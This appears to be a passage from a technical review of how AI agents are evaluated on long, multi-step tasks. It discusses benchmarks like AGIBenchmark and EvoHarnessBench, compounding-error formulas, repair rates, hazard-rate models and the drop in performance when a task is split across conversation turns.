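SR was 22 to 40 points higher for 12 of the 13 agents, even though it allowed one attempt instead of four. The ranking also changed, with Opus 4.6 placing first when starting from the reference solution and third when starting from its own work.

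Some of this gap comes from the scoring rule. An agent that fails round 3 of 10 gets no credit for rounds 4 to 10, even those it could have solved. The conversation also carries over in the persistent condition, so some of the harm that seems to come from bad code may come from a long, cluttered conversation. Still, 57% of the rounds that failed in the persistent condition were solvable when starting from the reference solution. The figure was only 15% in round 1, where the two conditions start out the same because there is no earlier work, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difference is due to luck. It rose to 59% by round 7 and was over 80% beyond round 12.

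Even EvoCode-Bench, which tests how an agent copes with its own earlier design choices, doesn't test whether the agent can repair a program it has broken, because the first failed round ends the attempt. Shen and colleagues left repair out on purpose. If an agent could continue after a failure, a later failure might be due to poor maintenance, poor repair or a hard instruction, and readers couldn't tell which from the score. They suggest a separate protocol for recovery.

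Schmid reports that agents on the benchmark more than doubled their success rates when they tracked requirements in a document, but the underlying figures compare types of task rather than agents' habits. In four of the 26 tasks, the testers put the requirements in a project document. Agents averaged 50.1 on those tasks and about 21 on the rest. The document may have helped, or those four tasks may have been easier.

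### AGIBenchmark: one task under three conditions

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate capabilities by changing one thing about a task and keeping the rest the same. They wrote 24 task families, three in each of eight areas such as travel, finance and software, with one task per family. In November 2026, they ran 15 open-weight models on every task, using the same harness and the same limits on steps and output. Each model ran through 72 episodes, for a total of 1,080.

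In the baseline condition, all the information is final from the start. In the correction condition, the agent starts with one outdated fact and receives a correction when it first uses that fact, for example that a conference has moved forward by a day or an expense limit has changed. The final facts, acceptable results and verifier are the same in both conditions. For each task, the builders also checked that a scripted solution based on the old fact fails, since otherwise an agent could pass by ignoring the correction.

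The third condition covers the 12 families in which the agent has to change something, such as a booking or a ledger. The first time the agent performs the key operation, it gets an inconclusive reply, such as "processing". Each task runs twice, once where the operation took effect and once where it didn't, and the agent sees exactly the same thing in both runs until it investigates. If the operation were the €16 charge to Ms Lind's card, the possibilities would be as follows.

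| What the agent does next | If the charge went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the card again | Ms Lind pays twice | Correct result |
| Finishes without checking | Correct result | The €16 is still unpaid |
| Looks at the payments table first | Correct result | Correct result |

Neither careless strategy works in both runs, so only an agent that checks can rely on getting both right.

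In the baseline, the two best models completed 22 of the 24 tasks, and three models completed none. The corrections lowered the number of successes from 129 to 97 across the 360 pairings of model and task. Of the 129 baseline successes, 52 became failures, while 20 of the 231 baseline failures became successes.

The inconclusive reply had a more striking effect.

| Condition, on the 12 state-changing tasks | Episodes completed |
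|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 of 180 |
| Inconclusive reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Inconclusive reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

This is close to what one would expect from agents that finish without checking, and the event logs support this explanation. The inconclusive reply came up in 310 episodes, and in 235 of those the agent neither looked up the state of the operation nor successfully repeated it. In most of these 235 episodes, the agent just submitted its work. Agents completed the task in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect, and in none of the 116 where it hadn't. The two models that were best in the baseline did no better than this pattern suggests. Each had completed 11 of the 12 baseline tasks, but with the inconclusive reply they completed 12 and 11 of 24 episodes. A test in which the operation always took effect would have missed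 the problem.

Looking up the state didn't guarantee success either. In the runs where the operation had failed, 30 agents checked the state first, but there were only 14 successes of any kind.

The biggest limit of these results is that no model attempted the same task twice under the same conditions. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a task with or without a correction, one run of each will show a change half the time, with gains and losses equally likely, so an individual change means little. The overall imbalance of 52 losses to 20 gains is harder to attribute to luck, but the pairings aren't independent, because the same tasks recur for every model. Three tasks account for 19 of the 52 losses. The three software tasks had seven gains and only one loss, which is odd for a condition that should make tasks harder. This could be luck, or the notice may have drawn the models' attention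 to a rule they would otherwise have overlooked.

Eleven episodes accidentally ran twice during the experiment when work moved between rented machines, and the results show how unstable a single run can be. The three pairs that ran on the same machine matched exactly. All eight pairs that ran on machines with different graphics drivers diverged, and five of those differed in their score or in whether the correction arrived.

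The correction condition is also narrow. It mainly measures whether an agent takes in an announced correction, because in most families the notice arrives before the agent has used the old fact. In the software tasks alone, the notice arrives after the agent has begun to write. Zhu, Wang and colleagues decided to split the third condition by outcome after seeing scores, but a gap of 67 to 14 doesn't depend on a subtle choice of analysis. The models were compressed versions small enough to run on a single workstation or graphics card, so their completion rates don't show how well leading systems would do.

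### When state outlasts the task

Every AGIBenchmark episode starts with a new session and a freshly built environment. A real assistant rarely gets such a clean start. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes its work as a stream of tasks $S_1, \dots, S_N$. When task $S_i$ arrives, the environment is in state $E_i$ and the agent has a memory store $M_{i-1}$ left over from earlier tasks. Leaving luck aside, the result of the task is

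$$X_i = f(S_i, E_i, M_{i-1}).$$

A full reset restores the same $E$ and $M$ before every task, so $X_i$ depends only on the task. Without the reset, $X_i$ also depends on the earlier tasks and how the agent handled them.

The same agent can then get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on their order. Suppose the railway's agent keeps notes, and its first customer has a ticket with a €15 change fee. The agent writes down "change fee: €15", and from then on it overcharges Ms Lind and everyone else with a Saver ticket. If the first customer had asked it to compare the fees on two kinds of ticket, it would have noted both and charged everyone correctly.

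For the same reason, the results are no longer independent samples. One bad note can cause twenty failures, which tell the tester about one mistake and not twenty. If results in the same stream have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tasks in streams of length $m$ carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. With 200 tasks in ten streams of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, this is 200 / 6.7, or about 30. To find out how much the score varies, the tester has to reset everything and run whole streams again, in more than one order. Repeating single tasks from the middle of a stream won't do it.

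The tester should decide what to reset based on the claim being tested. To measure learning, the tester should keep the agent's memory and reset the environment. Otherwise, the agent may do better simply because something it fixed last time is still fixed. STATE-Bench works this way. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping, each with its own database and run five times. The project's documentation, Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* (2026), describes a main track that tests an agent directly and a memory track that adds records of training tasks and a way for the agent to retrieve lessons from them. Since the lessons come from separate training tasks, the order of the test tasks needn't matter.

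Without memory, GPT-5.1 succeeded in all five runs on only about 30% of the travel tasks. Microsoft calls this inconsistency the kind of failure that memory should reduce. That may be so, but an agent's results on an identical task can vary for reasons other than a lack of experience, so only a comparison with and without memory can show that memory helps. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reports an improvement of about 5% from the company's own memory product on STATE-Bench and τ-bench.

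Even a clear gain would not show that the lessons caused it, because retrieved notes also lengthen the prompt and may remind the agent to be careful. *PAST-Bench* (2026) combines cold, learning, evaluation and control episodes so that testers can trace a gain to something specific the agent retained. A simple control would be to give the agent equally long notes from unrelated tasks.

### When the tools or the world change

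The tools may change between tasks as well. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) releases the tools for 802 existing tasks in three to six stages, starting with the most widely used. Other versions release written procedures ("skills") or specialist helper agents instead. After each stage, the benchmark retests the agent on the earlier, unchanged tasks. One mode starts a new agent at every stage, so any systematic loss on old tasks must come from the larger harness. In the other, the agent can learn and carry its memory forward.

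The best memory method raised GPT-5's pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6% on 454 office tasks, but lowered it from 12.2% to 10.1% on 63 tasks from a different source. Evidence that an agent "learns from experience" therefore needs to come from more than one kind of task.

Ke and colleagues also tested the effect of order directly. When the memory agent practised with all the tools from the start instead of in stages, it scored 37.9%, almost the same as before. In a test of agents that write their own skills, the best method scored 23.6% when it learned from all its experience together and 22.1% when it learned in stages. Differences of about a point are no larger than the spread the paper reports for many of its results, so these experiments show little harm from learning in stages. They don't rule out larger order effects like the one with the €15 note, because the stages always came in the same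 order.

The evidence that a larger harness makes agents forget is less clear than the headline figures suggest. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reports relative losses on old tasks of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helper agents in its overview, but the project's website gives 34.7% as the largest loss. The largest loss comes from a set of 63 tasks, of which the agent passed only about 4%, so two or three tasks could account for most of the difference.

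It is useful to score old and new tasks separately, because an average can hide opposite changes in the two. In one experiment with skills, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt improved results on old tasks by 14.9% but worsened them on new tasks by 4.0%.

In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, the world changes while the agent works. Each of its 200 tasks is a personal errand, such as a family trip or a dispute with a landlord, that typically runs for about a month of simulated time. The benchmark has 7,453 scripted events, and the agent gets no message about roughly a fifth of them. If a flight is delayed without notice, for example, the agent will find out only if it checks again. AGIBenchmark's corrections always come with a notice, so it tests whether an agent keeps track of changes it is told about, while VibeLifeBench also tests whether the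 agent checks for changes on its own.

Seven models each attempted every task three times. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.5 out of 100, a score based on the weighted share of checks passed rather than the share of tasks completed. All seven did worse as the month went on. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the stage-by-stage checks in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last third, and the other models fell by 10 to 15 points.

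VibeLifeBench can't show whether the agents lose track over time or whether silent changes cause their failures, because it has no matched condition for either. Later checks may be harder in themselves, and some depend on bookings that the agent should have made weeks earlier. Testers could check the first explanation by starting agents at the last third of a timeline, with the first two thirds completed correctly, as EvoCode-Bench does with its rounds. They could check the second by running the same timelines with every silent change announced.

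## What accuracy on one step implies for a task of many steps

The system that scores 85% on questions about refund rules may score only 50% on issuing refunds because issuing one takes several steps. This popular explanation doesn't require a flaw in either test. If a refund takes four steps and the system gets each one right 85% of the time, it will get all four right only 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time.

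The explanation rests on four premises:

1. The agent gets a step right with probability $p$.
2. That probability is the same at every step, early or late.
3. The steps are independent, so an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
4. The agent never repairs an error, so a single one fails the task.

The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. To find the task length at which success falls to some level $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

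$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

This length is the horizon. At $s = 0.5$, the agent completes half of its tasks.

| Accuracy on one step | Success on 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, the horizon is roughly $\ln(1/s)/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% can do tasks ten times as long, even though its score on a single-step benchmark barely changes.

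The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use. A model that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly has a true accuracy between about 98.2% and 99.5%. Even when all four premises hold, its horizon could therefore be anywhere from 38 to 138 steps.

### Errors that cluster

Suppose two agents each get 99% of their steps right on tasks of 100 steps. The first has one run in a hundred that goes wrong from the start, with every step in it wrong, and its other runs are perfect. It completes 99% of its tasks. The second makes exactly one error in every run and completes none. In general, without repair, step accuracy only confines task success to the range

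$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{success}) \;\le\; p,$$

and the independent case, 37%, is one point inside it.

Real errors seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4. Its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have made later attempts more likely to fail, or some files may be harder to edit. We can't separate these explanations using observed runs, because the errors weren't assigned at random.

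### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues did assign errors at random, in a task simple enough that a model couldn't fail for lack of knowledge or a plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is worth 12 and the second −30, the correct replies are 12 and −18. The total exists only in the conversation, so the task has many turns but no files or records to change.

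The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant per-turn accuracy $p$ would have to be about 95.5% to produce that result.

However, the model's accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this turn accuracy by checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The fall could be due to the growing length of the text, the model's earlier mistakes remaining in the conversation, or both.

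To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. In much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect, but planted errors still lowered accuracy. They call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

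Qwen3 models that reason before replying largely didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The test also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and their reasoning at turn 100 didn't refer back to their previous answers.

Reasoning also let models process many words in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures are for 2025 models and are now of historical interest, but they show that a single-step test distinguishes poorly between models near the top of its scale. By the horizon formula, step accuracy was 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would probably score 100% on a test of 1,000 single additions.

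### Later work on earlier mistakes

Reasoning protects models less fully from earlier mistakes on other tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On 13 hard competition problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8% and GPT-5 from 87.5% to 81.7%. On another set of problems, GPT-5's accuracy didn't fall. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Reasoning probably helped more on the running sum because a model can redo the addition without looking at its old answers, whereas here it had to study the wrong solution.

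*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models chose a wrong answer on a multiple-choice science test, over 75% of those answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. With four options and one planted mistake, picking at random among the wrong options would repeat it about a third of the time.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that even a single run can have several error rates, in which case one average for $p$ would describe none of them. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 ledger entries. For each entry it had to increase a counter, add two numbers and recognise whether it had seen the entry before. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in addition stayed at around 0.4% per step. Its error rate in recognising repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run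 to 1.1% in the second, partly because the second half contained repeats from much further back.

Serval then changed the counter in the model's history to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually within one step. Without the reminder, every later step is correct by Sinha and colleagues' definition of turn accuracy, because the model adds 1 each time, but wrong by the definition a customer would use. A tester has to know which definition a step accuracy is based on before putting it into the formula.

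Accuracy on a step can also depend on the length of the whole task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of this gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps.

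In the 48-step runs, the model did much worse in the second half than in the first. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In Zhao's first experiment, the actual completion rate was about 50 percentage points below that square on average. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. EvoCode-Bench's coding agents likewise did much better when they started each round from a correct program.

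### What repair does to the arithmetic

All of these effects make long tasks harder than $p^n$ implies. Repair works in the other direction. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the formula still applies with an effective step accuracy of

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-r).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, the effective error rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the effective accuracy is 0.999. Success on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the 50% horizon becomes ten times as long, rising from 69 steps to 693, even though $p$ is still 0.99.

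Measured repair rates are often far below 90%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks, as judged by a stronger model. According to the formula, repair at this rate extends the horizon only from 69 steps to 85 when $p = 0.99$.

The chance of repair also depends on how quickly the agent detects the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a contaminated run recovers with probability $r_1$ or fails permanently with probability $b$, so the share of errors that are repaired is $r_1/(r_1+b)$. With the paper's illustrative $b$ of 0.05, $r_1$ would have to be 0.45 for 90% of errors to be repaired.

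In computer-use tasks, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six agents take over at various points after a serious error. Together, the agents recovered in 48 of 619 cases immediately after the error, 16 of 401 cases ten steps later, and none of 180 cases 25 steps later. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent, recovered in 15 of 51 cases immediately after the error, but in none of its seven cases 25 steps later. These recovery rates are probably lower than for errors in general, because the errors were root causes of trouble rather than small slips.

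Agents also sometimes undo their repairs. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, 13 of 84 runs that had corrected an error on one set of tool-use tasks later undid the correction. Repairs also take extra steps. Counting unsuccessful attempts, GPT-6.1-sol made 21 model calls per full recovery, and Llama-3.3-70B made 415. An agent's repair rate will therefore fall if the harness stops it early.

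The fourth premise, that an unrepaired error is fatal, is also wrong. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Some errors are evidently harmless, since agents sometimes succeeded without repairing any. An agent can also repair every error and still fail the task. In the example of Ms Lind's ticket, searching the wrong day's timetable wastes a step, but cancelling her non-refundable booking loses €40 that no later step can recover.

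A harness can also catch errors before they take effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For a 50% chance of a perfect run, the error rate per move must be below about 7 in 10 million. The system sampled at least three answers for every move, chose one by vote, and finished without an error. Voting works if the samples contain different mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gained very little from majority voting on their running-sum task, perhaps because the samples tended to contain the same mistakes.

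### Does an agent have a half-life?

The formula also has a version for time instead of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured how agents' success falls as tasks get longer, using the time a person needs as the measure of length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This chance of failing next, given success so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive element:

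$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate.

The model has one free parameter for each agent, and it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He also found that people's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was above 20%.

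A constant hazard also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of $T_{50}$. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it was a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted the same kind of data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

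$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a $T_{50}$ of one hour, the two models' predictions differ greatly on tasks much shorter or longer than an hour.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ |
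|---|---|---|
| Task length for 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Task length for 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The hazard measured across many tasks can fall over time even if the agent does not become safer as it gets further into any one task. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the hazard in each task is constant. Average success falls to 45% in the first hour and then takes more than three and a half hours to halve again. By then nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves the general result that a Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

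Zhao also reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task, and found no evidence of falling hazards and some evidence of rising ones in leading models. That interpretation holds only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, an assumption that failed in Zhao's own experiment. The half-life is therefore best understood as a rough summary of one set of tasks, and it doesn't show what happens during a run.

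### "How Fast Do Agents Rot?"

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) comes closest to applying $p^n$ directly to benchmark scores. Mittal ran nine models on four artificial tasks of increasing length, with 10,664 runs in total. Three tasks give the model a series of operations, such as changes to account balances. In the fourth, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain from one item to the next. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

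Among three candidate curves, $p^n$ fitted best for 28 of the 36 pairings of model and task. This does not establish $p^n$ as a law, since only three curves were compared and some results on the hidden chain are far from the curve.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
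| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The last column is the predicted result, which is the square of the 8-step result. The three larger models fell much faster than predicted, while Qwen2.5-7B improved as the task got longer. Every measured result is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell, so chance may account for some of these differences. Mittal also finds that step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which contradicts the formula's assumption that $p$ is constant.

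Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because shortening the conversation history made success fall faster. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite on their running sum task, where showing the model only its most recent turns helped. This is probably because a running sum needs only the last total, while other tasks need information that shortening can remove. Zhao's longer lists also hurt performance, so length can't be ruled out as a cause in general.

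From an average step accuracy of 0.61, Mittal projects success rates for well-known benchmarks, including 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps, the length given for GAIA, and 0.24 for tasks of 100 steps. But 0.61 raised to the 8th power is about 0.02. No single step accuracy gives both projections, because 0.42 on 8 steps requires 0.90 per step and 0.24 on 100 steps requires 0.986.

The paper doesn't explain the calculation. The most plausible reading is that Mittal raised each pairing's own accuracy to the power of the task length, then averaged the results. An invented set of pairings shows that this can work. In this set, 24% have a step accuracy of 1, 26% have 0.95 and 50% have 0.25, for an average of 0.61.

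| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 to that power | Average over the invented pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.33 | below 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.24 | below 0.0001 | 0.24 |

On this reading, 0.24 means that about a quarter of the pairings almost never fail and the rest almost always fail, not that a typical agent completes a quarter of its 100-step tasks. The projections also assume that a step in GAIA is as hard as a step in Mittal's artificial tasks, and the paper has no evidence for this. They shouldn't be used as forecasts for any of the benchmarks named.

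### Working backwards from a task score

Inferring step accuracy from a task score is no easier. Suppose an agent completes 50% of its tasks, and any error it doesn't correct causes the task to fail.

| Steps per task | Errors repaired | How errors fall | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Independently | 93.3% |
| 100 | None | Independently | 99.3% |
| 100 | 90% | Independently | 93.1% |
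| 100 | None | One in each failed run | 99.5% |
| 100 | None | At every step of each failed run | 50% |

All five agents have the same task score. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know the number of steps, how much errors depend on one another, and the repair rate. The tester also has to measure step accuracy on the agent's own runs, for the same reason that a replay test can mislead.

To collect these figures, the tester has to run the long task and mark its steps, which already gives the task score without the formula. The formula is still useful as a baseline for finding out what went wrong. An agent may score far below $p^n$ because of its own earlier errors, longer inputs or steps that get harder. It may score far above $p^n$ because it repairs its mistakes or makes them all in a few runs. As an easy first step, Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at a few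 checkpoints fixed in advance.

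## The same tasks given in one step and in many

The most direct way to measure how much extra steps lower a model's score is a matched comparison, which gives the model the same tasks in one step and in many and grades both the same way. Suppose a tester gives a system 100 refund cases, each once as a complete question and once as a longer exchange, and marks both against the same answer. Harder cases can't explain a gap in scores, because every case appears in both formats. AGIBenchmark used the same design to measure the effect of a correction.

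Both versions must also carry the same information. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, state this as a condition. Let $I(\cdot)$ be the task-relevant information in a message. A single prompt $q$ is equivalent to a series of user messages $u_1, \dots, u_N$ if

$$I(q) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} I(u_i).$$

They study tasks in which no single message contains all the information needed, so the model can't be sure of the answer until it has combined several messages.

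### Snowballs in five messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) introduced the comparison that much of the later work starts from. In one of its problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to collect 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

They split this problem into five pieces: the question of how long Jay needs, the fact that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting. Each problem comes in three versions.

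| Version | What the model receives | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message | |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | The wording |
| Split | One piece per message, with a reply after each | The delivery over several turns |

A drop in score from the full version to the concatenated one would mean that the rewording had lost information or confused the model. A drop from concatenated to split comes from giving the task in pieces. In the split version, GPT-4o-mini plays the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and phrasing it to suit the conversation. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming. If it answers before the last piece mentions the melting, it will say three hours and then have to abandon that answer.

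Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, word problems, table captions, and summaries of long sets of documents. Each model attempted each version ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The experiment tests conversation rather than state in files or databases, since even in the tool task the model only writes the calls and never receives their results.

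The paper's introduction reports a fall from about 90% to 65%, but its detailed results show a steeper one. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the 15 models average about 84% on the full version and 49% on the split version. The headline figure, a 39% drop, averages the relative losses across models and tasks. These figures are now dated, since the newest models in the study were o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

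Rewording explains little of the fall, because concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores. They were this close partly because Laban and Hayashi ran trials before the experiment and dropped any problem whose concatenated score was below 80% of its full score. This filtering doesn't undermine the comparison between concatenated and split scores, which isolates the effect of giving a task in many steps instead of one.

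Two models were also tested with information repeated to help them keep track of it. These are the average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with each message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, then one last message repeating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

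The bottom row is the most informative because the last message holds the same information as the concatenated prompt, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it saw that information alone. Something in the earlier conversation lowered the score, and the most likely cause is the model's own premature answers. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed reasoning models wrong solutions.

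Two smaller experiments suggest that the number of turns does not itself cause the harm. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, two pieces were enough to cause the problem, and further splitting made little difference. A constant chance of error per turn would have produced a steady decline. When they had GPT-4o translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, it did no worse than when it received the whole document at once. A translator can finish each sentence without having to revise it later, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

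### Lost ability and lost consistency

A lower average can mean that a model has stopped being able to solve some problems, or that it now solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and Hayashi took the ten scores $S$ for each instruction and calculated

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. They call $A$ aptitude, a measure of the model's good runs, and $U$ unreliability, the distance between its good runs and its bad ones.

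Suppose a model averages 60% over ten problems. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The models in the experiment moved towards the second pattern when tasks were split rather than given in full, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%.

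On tasks marked right or wrong, this division can make the loss of ability look smaller than it may be. If a model solves a problem in nine out of ten runs from the full version and three out of ten from the split version, its 90th-percentile score is 100 both times. Its measured aptitude does not fall, although its chance of success falls by two thirds. The figures do show that the models could often still reach the right answer in a split conversation, which supports Laban and Hayashi's advice that users start again in a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

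The split version also allows more attempts. The full version allows one answer, but in the split version the grader checks every answer and the conversation ends at the first correct one. If the user mentions Jay's sister last, the model has everything it needs after the fourth message and gets another try if it answers wrongly. This rule favours the split version, so the gap would probably have been larger with equal numbers of attempts. Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) kept the rule in *SeDT* and note that it matters most for code. A program written from a partial request can already be correct, and a later reply might break it.

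### How much of the gap is habit?

In the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. Guessing early may cause the failures, or models may guess early more often in conversations that are already harder.

Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the habit in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They first trained the models on split maths problems to wait or ask for what was missing. In the second stage, they gave one copy of each model the whole problem in one message and another copy the split conversation, then trained the second copy to bring its word-by-word probabilities for the final answer closer to the first copy's. Both copies had the same information by that point, so the training signal was the same gap that a matched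 comparison measures.

They report the share of the gap that training closed,

$$R = \frac{\text{split score after} - \text{split score before}}{\text{concatenated score before} - \text{split score before}}.$$

| Model | Concatenated, before | Split, before | Split, after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

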